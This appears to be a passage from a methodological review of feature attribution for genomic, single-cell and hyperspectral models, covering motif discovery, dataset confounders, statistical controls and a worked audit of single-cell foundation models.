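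Counting motifs also discards their positions. *SeqMaestro* (2026) compares models of how the protein PTBP1 regulates exons. A classifier given counts of the motifs TF-MoDISco found reached an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.875 for a model that took position into account. Running TF-MoDISco separately on each part of the sequence preserves some of the positional information. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* describes doing this in 100-base regions around the starts and ends of genes. The original reason was that long masked stretches prevented the program from running on whole sequences.

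Some of the signal lies outside motifs. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, made 100,000 mutated copies of a sequence, computed an attribution map for each and clustered the whole maps. They found a diffuse background signal that barely changed across the mutated copies. It followed G and C content at one human promoter and was often rich in A and T in fruit-fly enhancers. Where the background was strong, it hid weak motifs, which became visible once the researchers subtracted it. The background was similar across models trained on two different laboratory assays, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either.

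Naming a motif can also go wrong. *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes* (2026) points out that the proteins CTCF and CTCFL recognise nearly identical motifs, so finding the motif doesn't identify the protein. According to *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes*, tiny differences in letter frequencies can also change a motif's best database match from one person to the next. The researchers therefore assigned each motif to a cluster of similar known motifs by a weighted vote. Liu and colleagues likewise named most of their motifs by protein family.

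### Finding faults in a hyperspectral model

For spectra, the simplest way to combine scores is to add up Shapley values within groups. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* did this in 2024 to look for faults in EAGLEEYES, the prize-winning model that estimates phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity in soil. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because EAGLEEYES is a classical model that uses hand-designed features, such as the slope of the spectrum. The 150-band version uses 1,200 of these features.

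The researchers summed the Shapley values by wavelength and, separately, by the transformation that produced each feature. The sums by wavelength were spread across the spectrum and revealed little. The sums by transformation showed that slope features had a large influence and most others had very little. Summing by wavelength is also only approximate for slope features, because each slope depends on several neighbouring bands.

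Ninety per cent of the predictions fell in a narrow range, so the model did badly on unusual soils. For phosphorus, the Shapley value of the most important feature levelled off once the feature reached 2, and further increases hardly changed the prediction. The reduced version of this model kept only three features, and its errors were 1 to 4 per cent larger than the full version's.

The researchers suggest that relying on so few features caused the narrow range. That is possible, but any model trained to minimise average error will make predictions close to the mean if its inputs carry little information about the soil. Retraining on three random features would have helped show whether the features chosen using Shapley values were more informative.

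Haidar and Oramas, Ma and colleagues, and others later applied band scores to neural networks. Researchers can also add up the local scores from Ma and colleagues' SSI within one type of land cover.

### What changes between datasets

In a linear model, the mean contribution of an input is

w(x̄ − x′),

where w is its weight, x̄ its average in the dataset and x′ its value in the reference. A difference between two datasets can come from any of the three. Suppose near-infrared reflectance has a weight of 2 and a reference value of 0.1, and averages 0.3 in winter and 0.5 in summer. Its mean contribution doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, although the model is the same. If the researcher instead uses each season's own average as the reference, the mean contribution is 0 in both seasons, which hides the change completely.

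The best control is to change one thing at a time. The table applies this to common differences between datasets.

| What changes | How it may show in the scores | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | high scores for stain colour or an enzyme's preferred letters | score samples that both laboratories measured |
| Species | new motifs, or familiar ones at different frequencies | run each species' model on both species' DNA |
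| Sensor | credit moves between neighbouring bands or splits among them | add up scores over the same wavelength regions |
| Cloud | high scores at cloud edges or in bands that detect cloud | compare clear and cloudy images of the same field |
| Season | band rankings follow the growth of the crop | compare images from the same stage of growth |
| Class balance | signed means move towards the commoner class | average within each class |
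| Reference sample | contributions shift across the whole dataset | score both datasets with both references |

The laboratory assay ATAC-seq uses the enzyme Tn5 to cut accessible DNA, and Tn5 prefers some sequences to others. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained a model without correcting for this preference and ran TF-MoDISco on 30,000 randomly chosen regions. The motifs found for the total number of cuts belonged to known proteins, but several of the leading motifs for the pattern of cuts along the DNA resembled Tn5's own preference.

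To correct this, they trained a small network on DNA outside the accessible regions, where it could learn little except the enzyme's preference. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict the signal that the first could not. Attribution applied only to the second network no longer produced Tn5 motifs. They also compared score profiles from ATAC-seq with those from an assay that uses a different enzyme. The average distance between the profiles fell from 0.15 to 0.10, where 0 means identical.

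The correction can introduce new errors. When Pampari and colleagues trained the first network on purified DNA, which lacks the proteins that package it in a cell, the corrected motifs were strongly biased towards G and C. The amount of data also affects which motifs appear. With fewer than 25 million sequencing reads, the models lost many of the rarest motifs, so a motif may seem to be missing from a cell type only because biologists sequenced that cell type less deeply.

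Pathology has a similar problem with stains. If one hospital uses a darker stain and also sends most of the cancer slides, high scores for dark tiles could reflect either the disease or the hospital. Comparing hospitals within each diagnosis, and rescoring slides after standardising their colours, would help distinguish the two. In a confirmed case of such a shortcut, networks used markers on X-rays to detect COVID-19.

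Species comparisons often change the model, the sequences and the sample size at the same time. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* uses a separate model for each species. *Conservation of regulatory elements with highly diverged sequences across large evolutionary distances* ran TF-MoDISco separately on 9,000 mouse sequences and 15,000 chicken sequences, then merged similar patterns. With a minimum group size of 30, a motif present in 0.25 per cent of sequences would give about 22 seqlets in the mouse and 37 in the chicken, so it would appear to be unique to chickens. Sampling the same number of sequences from each species avoids this.

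Nagai and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how sequence determines activity, which can occur between species or cell types. If how sequence determines activity changes, a faithful map from the old model may be wrong about the new cells. They also warn that models trained on many cell types tend to rely more on features the cell types share. Two cell types may therefore have similar maps because the model never learned what distinguishes them.

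The hyperspectral study compared two versions of the same soil images, one with 150 bands and one with 192, and the models relied on different features. Since the soil was the same, the difference must come from the bands or the training. All the images were taken on one day in March 2021, so the scores can't show how the rankings vary with season.

Class balance can also affect contributions by changing the reference. Suppose a model outputs 1 for forest and 0 for lake, and the reference is the model's average output over the dataset. The contributions for a forest image add up to 0.5 in a dataset that is half forest, but to 0.1 in one that is 90 per cent forest. Using the same reference sample for both datasets removes this difference.

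### Sampling without choosing the successes

Researchers often score only the inputs with the clearest signal. *CREsted*, which describes software for modelling regulatory DNA, uses the 1,000 or 2,000 regions most specific to each cell type. *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* uses the 2,500 elements with the highest predictions for each species and regulatory programme. This finds motifs efficiently but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. For example, a motif that matters in 60 per cent of the top 2,000 regions and 5 per cent of the other 98,000 matters in only about 6 per cent overall.

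A stratified sample gives both kinds of information. The researcher divides the inputs into groups by predicted value, samples randomly from each group, and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. Zhou, Huang and Li recommend that researchers report the distribution of results over all test inputs and state how they chose any examples they show. Showing the maps at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a quality measure would be more informative than showing the three best.

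Comparisons between datasets also need the level expected by chance. Han and Kim calculated that a randomly placed stretch of L bases in a window of N overlaps a motif of the same length by an average of

L / (N − L + 1).

For windows of 512 bases, the chance level of a recovery score ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 across 268 proteins because motifs differ in length. It also rises if binding sites cluster near the centre of the window, from 0.038 to 0.070 for CTCF. Han and Kim therefore convert a recovery score s and its chance level π into (s − π)/(1 − π), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. In their own models, GATA1 scored 0.48 on this scale, between CTCF at 0.56 and MAX at 0.31, although Zhou and colleagues had chosen GATA1 as a harder case than either. SP1 and TBP scored about −0.04, which is no better than chance.

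### Uncertainty and multiple comparisons

To get an uncertainty interval for an average score, a researcher can resample the inputs with replacement, recompute the average a thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results. The units to resample should be independent. Tiles from one patient resemble one another, as do patches from one satellite scene, so it is better to resample whole patients or scenes. With m tiles per patient and a correlation of ρ between them, n tiles carry about as much information as

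n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 1,000 tiles from ten patients and a correlation of 0.1, that is only 92.

These intervals apply to one checkpoint. For CTCF, Han and Kim's interval over inputs was ±0.019, but the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs was 0.066. For GATA1, three runs gave scores between 0.48 and 0.49, but two more gave 0.32 and 0.27, although the models were almost equally accurate. Three runs can therefore be too few to show how much scores vary between runs.

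Testing many features produces false positives. Checking 508 motifs in each of 189 cell types takes 96,012 tests, and about 4,800 would pass a 5 per cent threshold even if no motif had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest rank whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m.

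Suppose four of ten bands have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other six are above 0.05. At the 0.05 level, four bands pass without correction, three pass with Benjamini–Hochberg and one passes with Bonferroni. The three are a reasonable list to investigate further, but a claim about one particular band needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

Neither correction covers analyses that the researcher tried and left out. Four attribution methods, three references and two ways of averaging give 24 possible analyses. If these were independent, there would be a 71 per cent chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 with no real effect. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. A researcher can avoid the problem by trying analyses on half the patients, scenes or chromosomes, then choosing one and running it once on the other half.

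## A worked audit of single-cell models

In their November 2026 study of single-cell models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues faced nearly every choice described so far, so the study is a good example to follow from start to finish. They wanted to know whether the models base their predictions on the genes that biologists would expect. They examined two tasks: identifying a cell's type, and predicting how a cell responds to a perturbation, which raises or lowers the activity of one gene.

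### Choosing the models and the method

For cell typing, the audit used about 61,000 blood cells, in four broad types and 22 subtypes, and about 61,000 nuclei from brain cells, in seven types. It tested three Cell2Sentence models, with roughly 400 million to 2 billion parameters, and three versions of scGPT.

They froze each model and trained a linear probe on its last layer. Fine-tuning might have given more accurate predictions, but the scores would have described the new weights instead of the released ones. They could also have explained an earlier layer, and for comparison they trained probes at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. Information about cell type was spread over many tokens in the earlier layers, but by the last layers it was mostly in a single summary token.

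They chose the attribution method by experiment. For each method, they computed one deletion curve by removing the highest-scoring genes first and another by removing the lowest-scoring first, then subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A larger difference means a more faithful ranking. Both orders produce off-manifold inputs, so the subtraction cancels some of the effect of those inputs. The table gives this difference for three models. The two LRP rows use the different rules for attention heads described earlier.

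| Method | Cell2Sentence, 410 million | Cell2Sentence, 2 billion | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights treated as fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, relevance split between weights and values | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Input×Gradient | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

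LRP did best on all three models, with the researchers using whichever rule suited each one. Integrated Gradients nearly matched it on the smallest Cell2Sentence model but did worse than random scores on scGPT, where altering the genes it ranked lowest hurt the prediction more than altering those it ranked highest. Testing it only on the small model would not have revealed this failure.

The path from the reference to the input may have contributed to the result. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026), another audit of scGPT, points out that Integrated Gradients passes through embeddings that the model's preprocessing never produces. A different reference might also have changed the result.

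### Recovering marker genes

The researchers then checked whether the highest-scoring genes were known markers, the genes biologists use to recognise each cell type. For blood, they collected candidates from five databases and checked them against expression in their own dataset. They measured recovery by average precision,

AP = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)Pᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the share of all markers found by position i in the ranking, and Pᵢ is the share of genes up to that position that are markers. If a cell has three markers and they rank 1st, 3rd and 10th, the average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/10)/3 = 0.66. A random ranking of 200 genes with three markers would average about 0.04. That is more than twice the share of markers, 0.015, so the share alone would set the bar for chance too low. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show both levels.

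The LRP scores recovered markers better than chance across the models and tasks, and far better than ranking genes by their expression in the cell. This is good evidence that the probes' predictions draw on recognised biology, but expression level is a weak baseline because many of the most active genes in a cell are active in every cell, which makes them poor markers. Ranking genes by how far their expression exceeds the average over all cells would have been a harder test. Simple gene-level features of this kind matched attention in Kendiukhov's experiments.

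For blood subtypes, marker recovery was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, so low recovery might help flag doubtful predictions. But the comparison uses markers of the predicted type, and a misclassified cell probably expresses fewer of those markers. The gap may therefore come from differences in the cells' gene expression as much as from how the model uses their genes.

### Position and expression

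Cell2Sentence lists genes in descending order of expression, so a gene's position is confounded with its expression. An early gene may get a high attribution score because its expression is informative, or because the language model's causal mask raises the scores of early tokens.

The researchers divided lists of 200 genes into ten groups of 20 and added up the scores in each group. The totals fell steadily from the first group to the last in every Cell2Sentence model, most steeply in the largest. The researchers avoided calling this a shortcut because the most active genes may also be the most informative.

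One could test whether the scores reflect only position by comparing different genes at the same position, for example by checking whether markers in 50th place score higher than other genes in 50th place. Moving a gene down the list would not isolate the effect of position, because it also lowers the expression that the input represents. The marker test already provides some evidence, since ranking by expression is the same as ranking by position in Cell2Sentence. The LRP scores did much better than that ranking, so position alone cannot explain them. scGPT avoids this problem because it takes each gene's expression as a separate value.

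### Shared markers in context

Closely related cells often share markers. Effector memory CD4 and CD8 T cells, for example, share *CCL5* and *GZMA*. To find out how such genes help distinguish the subtypes, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split the difference between the two subtypes' logits into contributions from sets of genes:

f = Σ_L μ_L,

where μ_L is the contribution of the genes in set L acting together. An ordinary score per gene would have merged these interactions. They then made two queries. The full query adds up every term that includes at least one shared marker, and the isolated query adds up only terms that contain nothing but shared markers. If a marker contributes 0.1 alone and 1.2 in combination with some other gene, the full query gives 1.3 and the isolated query 0.1.

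They tested four pairs of T-cell subtypes, each with two shared markers, in the largest Cell2Sentence model and the scGPT model trained on the whole human body. The isolated query stayed near zero for every pair, while the full query varied widely and often favoured one subtype. They conclude that shared markers become informative mainly through interactions with other genes.

The conclusion is plausible, but the queries differ greatly in size. Two markers alone form only three sets, whereas the full query covers every combination of a marker with hundreds of other genes. The full query's results might be more spread out for any two genes, not just markers. Running the same queries on random gene pairs with similar expression would show how much of the difference is specific to markers.

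Differences in how often genes appear in the data also explain some of the shifts. *CCL5* and *GZMA* appear in the Cell2Sentence lists of both CD4 and CD8 cells, but much more often in those of CD8 cells, and the full query shifted towards CD8.

### A simulated cell with known regulation

Marker lists cover only a few genes, and nobody has a complete map of which genes regulate which in a real cell. For perturbation prediction, the researchers therefore simulated a system of 128 genes. Each gene has ten regulators, chosen at random, which raise or lower its activity. The state x of a cell changes according to

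dx = (Ax + b + γ)dt + noise,

where Aⱼᵢ is the effect of gene i on gene j, b sets the normal activity of each gene, and γ is the perturbation, which is zero except at the perturbed gene. The direct effects of a perturbation on the genes it regulates are Aγ. After the system settles, the average state satisfies Ax + b + γ = 0. Subtracting the same equation without γ gives a total change of −A⁻¹γ, which includes effects that pass through other genes.

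The researchers pretrained a 20-million-parameter scGPT from scratch on 8 million simulated cells. They then connected it to STATE, a network that predicts the responses of sets of cells, and fine-tuned the two on another 6 million. Because the findings come from a small model trained on simulated cells, the released scGPT models may behave differently. The simulation had two cell contexts that differed in half of their regulatory links. The researchers developed their analyses on the first context and finalized the protocol before running them on the second.

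The combined model, scGPT+STATE, predicted a response closer to the right perturbation's average than to another's in 96 per cent of comparisons. But its typical error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell. A similar problem occurs with real data, where only CellGemma beat an average-response baseline among the broad-coverage models that Wang and colleagues compared.

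### Recovering the regulatory links

The researchers used LRP to trace each gene's predicted activity back to two inputs: the perturbation input, which specifies the perturbed gene, and that gene's own activity in the unperturbed cell. They compared both sets of scores with the true network. As a baseline, they also compared the model's predicted changes in expression with that network.

To find the level expected by chance, they made 999 rewired versions of each network in which every gene kept its number of regulators and its number of targets. One way to do this is to take two links, A→B and C→D, and replace them with A→D and C→B. If k of the rewired networks match the scores at least as well as the true one does, then

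p = (1 + k)/1000.

Preserving each gene's number of links in the rewired networks keeps a method from outperforming this baseline merely by favoring genes with many regulators. Suppose ten genes each have 60 regulators while most have two. A method that ranks those ten first for every perturbation will find many true links without using any information about the perturbed gene. It would score higher on the true network than on networks with randomly placed links, but not higher than on rewired networks in which the same ten genes still have 60 regulators. Every gene in this simulation has ten regulators, so preserving the number of links made less difference than it would in a real cell, where the numbers vary widely.

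The scores for the gene's own activity recovered direct targets modestly, but better than all 999 rewired networks (p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 networks). They did not recover whether targets went up or down, or the total effects.

The failure on signs may come partly from the choice of input. These scores describe the gene's contribution in an unperturbed cell, but the simulated perturbations were randomly positive or negative. Even a score that correctly identified every activator and repressor would match the direction of the response only when the perturbation raised the gene, which is about half the time. Comparing the scores with the signs in A instead of those in Aγ would be a fairer test.

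Attribution scores for the perturbation input did about as well as the predicted changes in expression on all three measures, and slightly better on total effects. So did removing that input and recording how the predictions changed. Removal would have needed less computation, since one extra run covers all 128 output genes.

### Relevance and prediction quality

Attribution was more useful for finding predictions likely to be poor. For each perturbation, the researchers calculated the share of total absolute relevance that went to the perturbation input. This share had a rank correlation of 0.897 with prediction quality. The correlation fell to 0.666 after they adjusted for the size, spread and sparsity of the predicted changes, which can be measured without attribution.

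The link makes sense because the quality measure compares responses after subtracting the average response to all perturbations. A model that ignored the perturbation input would predict the same response every time and score close to zero. Removing that input lowered the score from 0.506 to 0.035.

Calculating the share doesn't require knowing the true response, so a biologist could use it to decide which predictions to trust. However, the model was trained on all 128 perturbations, so the correlation of 0.897 doesn't cover perturbations outside the training data, where a biologist would most need this help. The strength of the simulated perturbations also varied threefold. Stronger ones may be easier to predict and receive more relevance, and the adjustment may not have fully removed this effect.

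### Attribution as a training monitor

Researchers could also use attribution to follow what a model learns during training. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), an early example, applied LRP to 200 snapshots of each of six networks learning the video game Breakout. The networks recognised the ball before they could control the game well enough to play it. Relevance on the tunnel region of the screen kept growing until about epoch 80.

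Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested a monitor that would work with limited biological knowledge. For each perturbation, they listed the six genes with the largest measured responses and revealed only which of those six were direct targets. They calculated recall at 20, the share of these known targets that appear among the 20 highest-scoring genes. Average precision would have been unsuitable because it counts every other gene as a non-target, when the status of most is unknown.

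Recall rose between epochs 5 and 20 for every kind of score. At epoch 5, the relevance of the perturbation input already recovered more known targets than it did in models with random weights, but the predicted changes in expression did not. The researchers infer that information about specific perturbations emerged inside the model before it appeared in the outputs.

Epoch 5 was also the end of a training stage in which scGPT was frozen and only STATE was trained, so any early signal produced by fine-tuning must have arisen in STATE. The later gains could come from unfreezing scGPT or just from more training. Saving checkpoints at epochs 3 and 8 too would help distinguish the two. There were also only five random models of each kind, so a trained model no better than those five would still come first one time in six.

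Other evidence on using attribution to monitor training is less encouraging. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested attribution methods on images with planted features, such as watermarks, that networks had to use to become more accurate. For SHAP, the share of attribution on the watermark rose consistently with accuracy, but the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations of method and feature. A flat attribution curve is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped learning.

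Prediction errors are simpler to monitor. The *BMFM-RNA* software records the error for each gene every time it validates the model during training. This shows which genes the model is learning to predict, but not which inputs it uses.

### When only some links are known

The study's most important warning also stems from this limited knowledge. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared recall in the final model with two controls that many researchers would consider sufficient: replacing the known targets with random genes, and shuffling which perturbation each set of scores belonged to. Every kind of score clearly beat both controls, but none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired networks that preserve each gene's number of links.

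According to the researchers, the scores favoured strongly responding genes without distinguishing direct targets from the rest. Suppose a method places five of the six listed genes in its top 20, whichever of them are direct targets. Its recall will average 5/6, or 0.83. Average recall for random targets is only 20/127, or 0.16, so the method appears to have discovered regulation. But recall still averages 0.83 if the network is rewired so that different genes on the same list are the direct targets. The apparent success came from choosing a list of strong responders, which the scores also rank highly.

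This is compatible with the earlier p-value of 0.001. That test ranked all 127 other genes, and direct targets are more common among strong responders, so a method can find them just by favouring genes that respond. When all the candidates respond strongly, a method has to separate direct effects from indirect ones, and the scores showed no sign of doing so. The rise in recall during training has the same limitation. The model may have been learning only which genes respond, so the rise is not evidence that it learned the network.

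The negative result isn't conclusive either. With ten regulators per gene, only about 60 of the 768 listed genes would be direct targets in a rewired network by chance. Recall based on so few links varies a lot from one rewired network to the next, and that variation could hide a modest ability to pick out direct targets. A biologist with a short list of known links would have the same difficulty, without the full simulated network to check against.

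### Scoring genes across millions of cells

In a May 2026 study in *Nature Biotechnology*, Gold and colleagues instead used attribution to score each gene's influence on a model's internal representation of a cell, without training a probe. Their software, Genentech's *SIGnature*, works with four families of single-cell models and offers Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient.

Attributing a cell's embedding to its genes requires no labels, so it can cover very large collections of cells. But the scores depend on how the embedding's many numbers are reduced to one target output. A high score means that a gene affects the embedding, which might reflect the cell's type, its state or the laboratory that measured it.

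Computation time depends heavily on the model. In Genentech's *Tutorial 2*, applying Integrated Gradients to 550 cells took just over a second with SCimilarity and five and a half minutes with scFoundation. At those speeds, 2.3 million cells would take about an hour and a half with SCimilarity and 16 days with scFoundation.

That is the size of the main example in Genentech's *Tutorial 1*, which analyses 2,338,447 monocytes and macrophages, two kinds of immune cell, from 3,443 samples in 244 studies. It looks for cells resembling a monocyte state called MS1, defined by a list of 99 genes, of which SCimilarity includes 86. The procedure has three steps:

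1. Average the stored attribution scores of the 86 genes in each cell.
2. Count the top 10 per cent of all cells as hits.
3. Calculate the percentage of hits in each sample, then rank diseases by their average.

Gold and colleagues concluded that the scores reveal an inflammatory programme shared across diseases. The ranking is a quick way to find diseases worth investigating, but 10 per cent of cells will count as hits even if the programme is active in none of them. A disease also needs only three samples to enter the ranking. If all three came from one laboratory, a high rank could reflect that laboratory's methods.

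Genentech's *Tutorial 3* runs a basic check on two artificial sets of cells. Cells made from random counts had very few hits, and cells made to resemble MS1 had many. This confirms that the procedure responds to the right genes, but averaging the expression of those genes would probably pass the same check. Ranking the diseases again by average expression would show whether the attribution scores add anything beyond expression.
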